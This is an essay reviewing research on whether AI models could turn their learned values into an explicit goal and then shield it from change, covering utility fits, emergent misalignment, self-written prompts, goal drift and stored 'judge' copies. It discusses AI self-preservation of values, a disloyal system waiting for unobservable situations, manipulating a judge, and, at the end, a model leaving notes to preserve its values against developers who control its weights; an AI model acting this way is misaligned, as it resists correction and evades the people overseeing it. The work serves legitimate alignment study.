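No published experiment seems to have tested the whole proposal, that a model would work out what it values, replace its learned values with the result, and then protect that result from change. In the closest studies, models write or edit a short statement of their values and then read it as an instruction, but their weights don't change. Most of the other evidence concerns a single premise of the proposal.

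### How well one utility function fits a model's choices

If a model's choices already fit a single ranking, its values may be less messy than the first premise assumes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They showed a model two outcomes and had it choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each pair 20 times, ten in each order, to estimate how likely the model was to choose each outcome.

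They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random quantity with average μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the AI should choose the better one about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

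For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of choices between pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy was higher for models that did better on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of about 0.76. These models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Larger models also gave a gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results.

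Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple readout on three Llama models to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. It did little better than chance on the model with 1 billion parameters, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities on the one with 70 billion. Larger networks therefore seem to contain information about how good an outcome is. This doesn't show that they have an explicit goal, because a readout can find information that the network doesn't use to choose between outcomes.

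Later work supports the main result. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

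### What a forced choice can hide

A test that accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer cannot record a lack of preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) retested a widely discussed finding from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favored some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison.

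Khan and colleagues' result shows that a forced choice can turn a gap or a tie into what looks like a preference, so testing whether a model has gaps in its values requires a method that allows for them. The result doesn't show that the original preferences were meaningless. GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that models deny ranking lives when asked directly. Khan and colleagues also tested only one model on this question.

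Models' answers also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and changed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a separate test with job applications, asking models to explain themselves before giving a rating significantly changed their ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

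Some models' preferences stay much more consistent than others' when a question is reworded. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used choices between hotel rooms to infer how much models would pay for various features. Rewording the scenarios made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices and more to GPT-4o's, while Llama 3.3 70B's choices sometimes implied that it would pay to avoid a feature it otherwise favored. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) tried three wordings of a question about paying people in different countries for their time. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave similar answers under all three. GPT-5.4 Mini valued time almost equally across continents under one wording but not under the other two.

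### One noisy ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistencies as random variation around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the assumption implies that it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four subjects: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and which of two people a runaway car should kill.

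The models broke this rule too often for random variation to explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman before the athlete. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings, each with some probability of determining a given answer. It usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. In the runaway car dilemmas, six of the seven models needed the equivalent of roughly two to five rankings. Gemma 4 31B needed only one, which mostly protected children and pregnant women.

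This is some of the best evidence for the first premise, but the rankings may not be values. Several models also needed more than one ranking to compare city populations, where there is a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and a model could be confused in the same way about moral questions. They acknowledge that related errors across several comparisons could look like multiple rankings, and that they have no independent check that the rankings exist inside the network.

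The two sets of results are compatible. A single ranking can predict over 90% of choices when many of the outcomes differ in value as much as a coffee mug and a discovery in physics, and still fail systematically when the options are closer. Chawla and colleagues also tested fairly small models. More capable models probably have more coherent preferences, so the AIs best able to rewrite their values may have the least need to. But rewriting values as an explicit goal would also require settling the close cases, and 92% accuracy on a mixed set of outcomes is little evidence about those.

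### Broad tendencies from narrow training

Training can give a model broad tendencies that nobody asked for. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known example, an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. The models then began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented the flaws as educational.

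A model could have learned only to write bad code, but according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Soligo and colleagues showed that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than this narrow solution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that this is because the network already represents various personas before fine-tuning, so training only has to strengthen one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, identified a "toxic persona" feature in the network's activity that researchers could use to increase or reduce the harmful behavior. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data had nothing to do with alignment.

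This resembles Ngo's suggestion that gradient descent might systematize a model's values. It relies on training being biased toward simplicity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) supports the existence of this bias by citing experiments in which networks learned simpler functions first. If the bias is strong enough, the first premise could be false.

However, this tendency may be narrower than it looks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Before the fine-tuning, it measured how far 822 test questions were from the training data in each model's internal representations. The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting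 medical advice as code, or code as advice, in the training data cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. If a model had acquired a single goal of causing harm, the format of its training data should not matter so much. Its new tendency looks more like another learned value that applies in some situations and not in others.

It is also unclear how much the experiments show about normal training. Minder and colleagues, cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, argue that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples. Li and colleagues also used another language model to score how harmful the answers were, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human scores.

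Gradient descent produced the effect, whatever its extent, without any deliberate choice by the model. Nobody described the narrow and broad solutions to the model and asked which it preferred, and the original model would presumably have objected to becoming harmful. The new tendency also replaced much of the model's earlier helpfulness instead of treating it as a special case, so the change wasn't a good systematization of its existing values. The experiments are more useful as a warning that if an AI tried to convert itself by fine-tuning a copy on examples of its new goal, the copy could learn something much broader than the examples.

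### Whether preferences guide behavior

An AI that stated its preferences accurately could still be wrong about what drives its behavior. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences they had measured affected the quality of models' work. They asked each model to write an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt said the work was part of a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The two versions of the prompt differed in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. Three language models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the test could detect changes in quality.

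| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked highly, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against none | 40.5% |

Whether a model preferred an outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models could do better work when asked, and did worse work for harmful causes, so the result wasn't simply due to an insensitive test. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but the worse work for harmful causes suggests that they gave the prize some weight.

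Preferences may have more influence on other kinds of behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agent's work led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but persistence is different from quality of work, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

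These results create a problem for the fourth premise, that the converted goal is still the AI's own. Suppose a model slightly favors one country's citizens when forced to choose, but this preference has no effect on the rest of its work. If the model wrote down its utilities and adopted them as a goal for everything it did, the preference would start to influence its essays, plans and advice. The goal would match the model's recorded choices but still make it behave very differently.

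A model's description of itself also seems less stable than its decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about their values and a set of scenarios that required a decision, using five wordings of each. Scores on the questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average, and decisions in the scenarios by 2.5%. An AI trying to find out what it values should therefore probably rely more on its decisions than on its self-description. But steady decisions can still be hard to summarize, as Findeis and colleagues found when they tried to turn human judgments into principles.

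### Models that write their own prompts

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* is the study that comes closest to testing conversion. Its author, Oleg Stroganov, let six models write their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, try it in conversations, adopt it and repeat, or declare itself finished. Some runs had no assigned goal, while others asked the model to make itself happier or better.

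The two Claude models always stopped on their own, usually after a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs, and when Stroganov let one of the others continue, GPT-4o was still rewriting its prompt after 101 rounds. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from its prompt. Still, for each of the five models Stroganov could check, the final prompts were closer to that model's own answers when asked directly what it valued than to any other model's answers.

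*When LLMs Modify Themselves* also tested whether the new prompts improved the models' answers. For questions the models had used in their own tests, Stroganov generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The model then judged the two answers, using its old prompt and without knowing which was which. A result counted only if the model gave the same verdict with the answers in reverse order.

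| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o described its changes as major advances, but they made no difference that it could reliably detect. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse. None of the models considered that a single test conversation might be misleading. These results are evidence against the third premise, that an AI could carry out the conversion competently, although these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. The comparison also measured which answer was better, not whether the model's values had changed, so a new prompt could have altered the model's choices without affecting the result.

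In one of the runs about happiness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It tested this version in more than 15 scenarios and found that it worked as well as a 50-word one. The eight words contributed very little to this result, because the same network read them and had already learned to be honest and curious. The run is therefore weaker evidence of extreme systematization than it appears. To measure how much of Sonnet's values the prompt contained, someone would have to give it to a system that didn't already share them.

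### Agents that edit the values they work under

A written value statement can have large effects when a task leaves room for them. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) put short value statements in the instructions of a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5. One favored openness to change, for example, and another favored conservation. For each statement, the agent spent 15 sessions improving a program for each of six tasks, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

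Agents told to value openness generally wrote longer and more complex programs and scored higher than those told to value conservation. On a programming contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. The value statements mattered less when the agent had less freedom. In the game 2048, the gap between the best and worst average scores was 1.81 standard deviations when the agent could rewrite the whole program, but 0.70 when part of it was fixed.

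Liang and colleagues then let agents revise their value statements while they worked on the contest problem. The differences between the groups shrank to about a third of their original size, as the openness agents did worse and the conservation agents did better. The model's own tendencies may have gradually replaced the values it had been given, or the agents may have learned what the task required, whatever values they started with. The revised statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. In Ngo's theory, this would be concretization, the opposite of systematization.

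Claude Sonnet's eight-word prompt and these growing statements suggest that models have no general tendency to simplify what they write about their values. The Claude models tended to write short prompts when describing themselves in general terms, but a similar model added detail when it had a difficult problem and a score to improve. An AI that used its explicit goal to make real decisions might also add detail to that goal.

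Liang and colleagues also rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules, as a concern for outcomes and as a description of good character, while trying to keep its meaning. All three versions led to lower scores than the original, and the drop was statistically significant for the rules and outcomes versions. An AI therefore should not assume that translating its learned values into words will preserve them. But Liang and colleagues wrote the original statements themselves, so their experiment shows how an agent responds to values someone gives it, rather than how well it can describe its own.

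### A direct test

Researchers could test the third and fourth premises with methods that already exist. They would need an open-weight model that is available in two versions: the finished assistant and the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. The test could go like this:

1. **Record the assistant's choices.** Give it several thousand decisions, each in several wordings and both orders, and always allow it to answer that it has no preference. In some cases, make it carry out what it chooses. Half of the decisions should resemble its usual work. The rest should be unfamiliar, such as what to do if it controlled a large company or could redesign other AIs.
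2. **Have it write its goal.** Let it study its choices in some of the familiar cases, then write a statement of what it values. Repeat this with different samples and with limits of 50 words, 1,000 words and no limit.
3. **Give the statement to the base model.** One copy would read the statement as an instruction. Another would train on examples that the base model had produced by applying the statement, so that none of the assistant's own answers could slip in.
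4. **Compare the copies with the assistant.** Use only decisions that the assistant did not study when it wrote its goal.
5. **Ask the assistant about the disagreements.** Show it both answers without saying which is its own, and ask which it endorses after considering the consequences.

Using the base model matters because a copy of the assistant would agree with the assistant even if the statement were useless. The researchers would also need to test the base model with no statement, with irrelevant text of the same length, and with a statement written by a different assistant. Since models tend to list the same values, such as honesty and curiosity, a generic statement might do almost as well as an accurate one.

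The numbers in the table are invented and illustrate how to read the results. The first row gives how often the assistant makes the same choice when it faces the same decision twice. A copy can't be expected to match the assistant more often than that.

| Agreement with the assistant's choices | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, asked again | 90% | 75% |
| Base model with the assistant's statement | 84% | 66% |
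| Base model with another assistant's statement | 80% | 64% |
| Base model with no statement | 70% | 60% |

In the familiar cases, the assistant's own statement closes 14 points of a 20-point gap, or 70%. Another assistant's statement closes 50%, so most of the improvement comes from values that assistants share. In the unfamiliar cases, the assistant's own statement closes only 40% of the gap. Its decisions are also less consistent there, which suggests that its values don't determine some of them.

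The fifth step would help show whether the statement described the assistant's values badly or improved on them. If the assistant usually endorsed its own answers, the statement would have left out things it cared about. If it usually endorsed the copy's answers, the statement might have removed lapses, or the assistant might just prefer whichever answer sounded more principled. The researchers could check for that preference by rewriting both answers in the same style.

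None of this would show that an AI has a reason to convert itself, because the researchers would have told it to write the goal. To test the second premise, they could show the assistant the results and let it choose among three options: keep its values as they are, keep the statement only for reference, or let the trained copy replace it. They would have to make the offer in many forms and carry out its choice, since a model may have learned what it is supposed to say about changing itself.

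## Protecting a written goal compared with protecting the whole network

According to the fifth premise, a written goal is easier to keep fixed than the network it came from, so writing its values down would be the safer way for a model to preserve them. The simplest argument for this is that a written goal can be stored reliably. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether institutions run by AIs could keep the same values for millions of years. In a forum thread about the paper, also titled *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden considered AIs whose goals were cleanly separate from the rest of their cognition, so that learning never changed them. Such an AI could keep its values in a file with enough backups and error correction, and would need few of the paper's other precautions against drift.

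### Keeping a file intact

Bits in computer memory occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The simplest protection is to store each bit several times and regularly reset all the copies to whatever value most of them have. With five copies, the bit is lost only if at least three flip between resets.

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden estimated how well this would protect a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, for a billion years. The estimate assumes that each stored bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any given day and that the computer resets the copies daily. The chance that three of five copies flip on the same day is then about

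10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³²

because there are ten ways to pick three copies out of five. A billion years has about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days and a petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the chance of any error at all is roughly 1 in 10,000.

| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that corrupt it | A petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Over 99% of the bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | 2 | About two million bits are wrong |
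| 5 | 3 | There is a 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an earthquake could destroy the whole machine at once. Finnveden would therefore keep the file in five places, using 25 petabytes in total, and replace any copy that was lost. Somebody would also have to supply electricity and new hardware for a billion years.

This method works well for a written goal and equally well for a network. A network with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 500 copies would fit in Finnveden's petabyte. In both cases, an AI can check that two copies are identical by comparing files. A short goal takes less space, but an AI with plenty of memory would hardly convert its values to save two terabytes.

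### The text needs a reader

Error correction keeps data the same and makes programs run as written. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, it does not prevent changes that result from processing data correctly. An AI has to learn new facts and new ways of solving problems, and whatever part of it reads the goal will be learning too. Suppose the file contains the rule "don't mislead users". After years of negotiating with other AIs, the AI might no longer count a technically true but misleading answer as a violation, even though the wording of the rule had not changed.

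Language-model agents already work from fixed written goals, and sometimes drift away from them. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in very long tasks, found that all the agents it tested drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and were under pressure to abandon the goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents mostly kept to the goal of maximizing profits for a fictional hedge fund, even under pressure. But when researchers started them with a record of work by weaker agents that had drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the goal. An AI that took over a long project would likewise have a record of its predecessor's work to read alongside its goal.

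Replacing the network that reads a written goal can also change what the goal requires. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked five models whether answers complied with each of 56 written rules, and the models disagreed about a significant number of the rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models meant to follow the same specification resolved conflicts within it differently. An AI that upgraded itself but kept the same goal file might therefore immediately start behaving differently.

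An AI could make its written goal harder to reinterpret by storing examples with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that people in different eras and cultures would interpret an instruction to be "just" differently, and proposes supplementing written principles with human decisions in particular cases. An AI could attach millions of its own past decisions. Later versions would still have to judge which past decisions a new case most resembled, but they would have much less room to reinterpret the text.

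### When the goal's concepts stop applying

Learning can also change the concepts in which the AI stated its goal, which is called an ontological shift. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states of the world satisfy the goal.

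De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model of the world into the old one and then apply the old utility function. If *s* is a state in the new model and φ(*o* | *s*) is the probability that it corresponds to the old state *o*, the new utility function is

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · *U*₀(*o*)

where the sum runs over all the old states. To find φ, a computer looks for translations in both directions that let each model do the other's job as well as possible. It takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the prediction back, and compares it with what the new model predicts. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what each model expects the agent to observe. It then adjusts the translations to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

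In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The first three columns of the table below give de Blanc's best result, with probabilities rounded. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third of the four old positions.

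| New position | Corresponding old position | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end survives, as most people would expect. The other goal is less clear, because old position 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and these are different places in the longer corridor. The translation favors the place next to the right end and gives half credit to the other. The original goal did not determine which place the agent should care about, so the translation added that preference.

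De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck at several different answers, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. Two copies of an AI could therefore translate the same goal differently. De Blanc rejects the option of avoiding the problem by stating the goal in terms of what the agent perceives. A new theory would not change the agent's perceptions, but the agent might manipulate its own senses instead of changing the world.

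Later work has made some progress on identifying which concepts are safe to use. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that predict the same observations using different internal concepts. It proves that one agent can be sure its concept translates into the other's only if the concept meets two conditions. Different parts of the world must be independent of each other given the concept's value, and any one of those parts must be enough to work out that value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. An agent can work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once it knows the temperature, the details of one chunk give it no more information about another. De Blanc's temperature goal may therefore be safer than it looked.

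Wentworth and Lorell also show that such concepts do not always exist, and nobody has shown that honesty or helpfulness is one of them. An AI could write its goal using only concepts that meet the conditions, but it would then be choosing its values partly for how well they translate. Ontological shifts can affect learned values too, since an AI that wants to help people needs some concept of a person. But researchers can test a stored network to see how the AI applied that concept in any case they choose, which would not be possible with only a sentence containing the word "people".

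### Whether the old values would go on acting

The AI that reads the written goal may still have its old values. One commenter on *Value systematization* argued that a written statement is only a map of someone's values. If so, protecting the statement would not protect the values themselves, which would still affect how the AI read the statement and which options it thought of. If those values drifted, the statement might help the AI notice but would not stop the drift. Something like this may have happened when Liang and colleagues' coding agents revised their value statements and their results became more alike.

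To prevent this, the AI would have to remove its old values while keeping the concepts it needs to interpret the goal, which may be difficult if the same circuits encode both. It could instead train a new network to follow the written goal, but that network would acquire its own tendencies during training, and its learned values might not match the goal either. The AI could avoid this problem only by interpreting the goal with an ordinary program that it fully understood, as Agent-4 partly does, or by learning to check trained networks well enough to be sure what they valued.

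Ruthenis argues in the comments on *Value systematization* that an agent would adopt a simpler value only as a stand-in and would periodically check it against its original values. The original values would override the stand-in, so the agent would need to protect them most.

### Storing the whole mind as a judge

An AI could protect them without converting anything. Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution store its goal as one or more complete minds, which it could start up whenever it was unsure what the goal required. They have in mind people or governments that want to preserve their values, and who would first have to build an AI that shared them. An AI preserving its own values could skip that step and save a copy of itself. The procedure would go roughly like this:

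1. **Save the original.** The AI stores its complete network in many places, with error correction.
2. **Limit what working copies learn.** Copies that need little memory return to a tested state often. Copies that must learn a lot work under the supervision of copies that have learned less.
3. **Start a fresh judge for hard cases.** When a working copy is unsure or the stakes are high, the AI starts the original from storage and tells it only what it needs to know.
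4. **Use several judges.** Each one reads a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The judges can also advise on how to brief the others, and then discuss the case.
5. **Act on the verdict, or play safe.** If the judges cannot agree, the AI picks an option that is clearly not disastrous, even if it is not the best.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) combines a judge like this with a written constitution. The rulers of a future state would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution and keep its original weights. They could later reload the original AI to check whether AIs that had kept learning still followed the constitution. The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

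A judge may change its mind as it learns about a case, and the AI has to tell whether the change is drift or a sensible reaction to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift.

| Sign of drift | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| The informed judge wants something that plainly contradicts what the original said it valued. | Let less informed copies compare the two. |
| A short, accurate summary of the judge's wishes would convince a less informed copy that it had broken a rule the original never wanted broken. | Have other AIs search for such summaries, and let less informed copies question the judge about its reasoning. |
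| The verdict depends on the order of the arguments, or on something else that the judge itself considers irrelevant. | Brief many copies in different ways and compare their verdicts. |

These tests use the AI's own standards, so it can run them without a complete statement of its values. That is a considerable advantage over checking a network against a written goal, because a disagreement between the two might mean either that the network had drifted or that the goal was wrong from the start.

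### What the judge costs

A stored copy of the AI has to learn what has changed in the world before it can act as a judge. Suppose the AI starts a 200-year-old copy of itself to decide whether a new kind of brain implant misleads its users. The copy would need to learn how the implant works, what users expect of it and how they agreed to it. Someone also has to choose what goes into the briefing, and the obvious candidate is a working copy, whose values may have drifted. If the judge reads very little, it depends heavily on that choice. It could read everything for itself, but then it may no longer think like the AI that was stored.

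Using several judges, like storing several copies of a bit, helps only when their mistakes are independent. If five judges each had an independent 10% chance of drifting while learning, a majority would drift less than 1% of the time. But one misleading argument could persuade all five, since they are copies of the same mind.

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Wei Dai gave an example of such a shared mistake. A civilization is permanently committed to creating as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure with the same resources. The argument relies on a flaw in how all the civilization's AIs reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. A written goal would not help, because the AIs would believe they were following it. Finnveden broadly agreed, and suggested that a very cautious civilization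 could stop all its AIs from doing anything that resembled philosophy, but added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that any filter could reliably catch flawed reasoning, and also asked how much a civilization would have to give up for such safety, since a method that fixed its values but lost 99% of what it could have achieved would not be very attractive.

The judge also keeps the conflicts and gaps in the original values. If the AI asked its judges to choose between completing 1,000 tasks that nobody wanted and honoring ten requests, they might choose whichever option they read about first. This would look like drift in the test that changes the order of the options, although the judges' values had not changed and had never ranked those two options. The AI could choose either option and record the choice as a precedent. Over time it would make its values explicit in the cases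 that came up and leave the rest of the network as it was.

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that AIs could store values accurately, but less sure that they could prevent drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, though they admit they have no argument that rules out every source. They also warn that repeatedly resetting and testing minds could be seriously wrong if those minds matter morally. An AI that cared about its copies might object for the same reason.

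### A goal that points to the judge

An AI could not start up a stored copy of its original network to judge every decision. It could instead give its working copies and successors a short goal, such as "do what the original would endorse". This pointer goal is explicit, but most of its content remains in the stored network. Agent-5's goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 is similar, except that Agent-5 protects Agent-4 while Agent-4 works out what it wants.

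Finnveden and colleagues expect an institution with very complex values to prefer an arrangement like this when communication is fast enough. It could put a lot of resources into getting the judge's interpretation right, and then everyone would use that interpretation. A system with a pointer goal would also have a reason to ask when it was unsure, while a system with its own slightly inaccurate copy of the values might act without asking.

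Pointer goals also make systems easier to check. An examiner can ask a system to predict what the judge would say about various cases and compare its predictions with the judge's actual answers. The examiner can then test whether the system is motivated to act on those predictions. Finnveden and colleagues think this motive would be clearer and easier to test for than agreement with a long list of values. But the examiner cannot create every situation the system may face, and a disloyal system could wait to act disloyally until it faced a situation that it knew nobody could have faked.

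However, a mistake by the judge would affect every system that relied on it. Using several judges and settling their disagreements first would reduce this danger. If the pointer is worded so that the goal is to get the judge's approval, a capable system could look for the briefing most likely to win it, like the clever child in Turner's example who tries to fool her mother. "Do what the original would endorse if it understood the case" is a better wording, but the system then has to know what counts as understanding.

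The table compares the three methods for an AI with messy learned values.

| | Written goal | Stored judge | Pointer to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the original values | Loses whatever the conversion left out or got wrong | Complete when stored, including lapses and conflicts | Depends on the judge and on how well systems predict it |
| Checking many copies | Comparing texts is easy, but checking how each copy reads them is hard | Comparing stored copies is easy, but copies that have learned need testing | Examiners can compare predictions with real verdicts, then test motives |
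| New situations | The reader has to extend the text | The judge has to learn about the situation first | Systems can ask if there is time |
| Main ways to fail | The reader changes, or the goal was wrong to begin with | A briefing misleads the judge, or learning changes it | The judge makes a mistake that spreads, or systems manipulate it |

### Whether any method would last

All three methods might fail in the long run. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik accepts that agents have strong reasons to preserve their goals but leans towards thinking that doing so would be very hard. A single AI agent with a clear utility function might succeed, but Tomasik thinks future AI could just as well be a society of interacting parts with no overall goal, like an economy or a human brain. What such a system pursues would depend on the balance among its parts,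 and protecting any one part would not keep that balance fixed.

Software also makes some kinds of drift easier. Human brains evolve slowly, which has helped keep some values stable, while an AI could change its goals or its whole architecture very quickly. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would have to prove its modifications correct, because even a small independent risk of failure adds up over a billion modifications. If each one had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have a 37% chance of surviving them all. At one in a hundred million, the chance would be about 0.005%. But proving that a modification to a large learned network is correct seems extremely difficult, and competing AIs might not take the time.

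A stored original could help here, because the AI could compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version. Tětek and colleagues calculated worst-case losses for agents that make small mistakes, but they assumed that nobody could correct the agent from outside. The original could provide that correction if later versions kept consulting it and if it understood what it was judging. Tomasik doubts that a human could usefully oversee a vast network of AIs that were much faster and knew far more, and an early AI might be no better able to judge its distant successors.

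Competition could also change which values are influential, even if no AI changed its own values. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks AIs might be able to keep their values in small, separate modules with many backups. Hanson still expects the overall mix of values among such AIs to drift, because some AIs would gain influence and others would lose it. An AI that devoted many resources to protecting its goals could lose out to one that didn't.

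Tomasik compares goal preservation to a hole that a golf ball may eventually roll into. Values could change for a very long time, but once an agent reliably preserved its goals, they would stay fixed unless something powerful disturbed them. This is a reason to think that goals may eventually stop changing, but not that the final goals will be the ones today's AIs have.

### Whether an AI would convert first

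An AI that wanted to preserve its goals would have good reason to save a copy of its network before trying to convert them into an explicit goal. Copying the network keeps all of the AI's values and doesn't require the AI to understand them. The AI could then convert them later, when it understood itself better, and check the result against the copy. If it converted them without keeping the original and made a mistake, it might have no way to find out.

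The stored judge also makes conversion less urgent, because the more slowly an AI's values drift, the longer it takes for the benefits of conversion to outweigh its drawbacks. Nobody knows how much a judge would slow the drift, but even a modest reduction would give the AI more time to wait for a better method.

An AI might still want a written goal if its systems had to act faster than they could consult a judge, or if it needed to show others what it wanted. It might also need one if it could not keep a copy of its network. A model whose developers control its weights, for example, may still be able to leave notes for later versions. Those notes might be the only way to protect its values, although its successor could read them and decide not to follow them.

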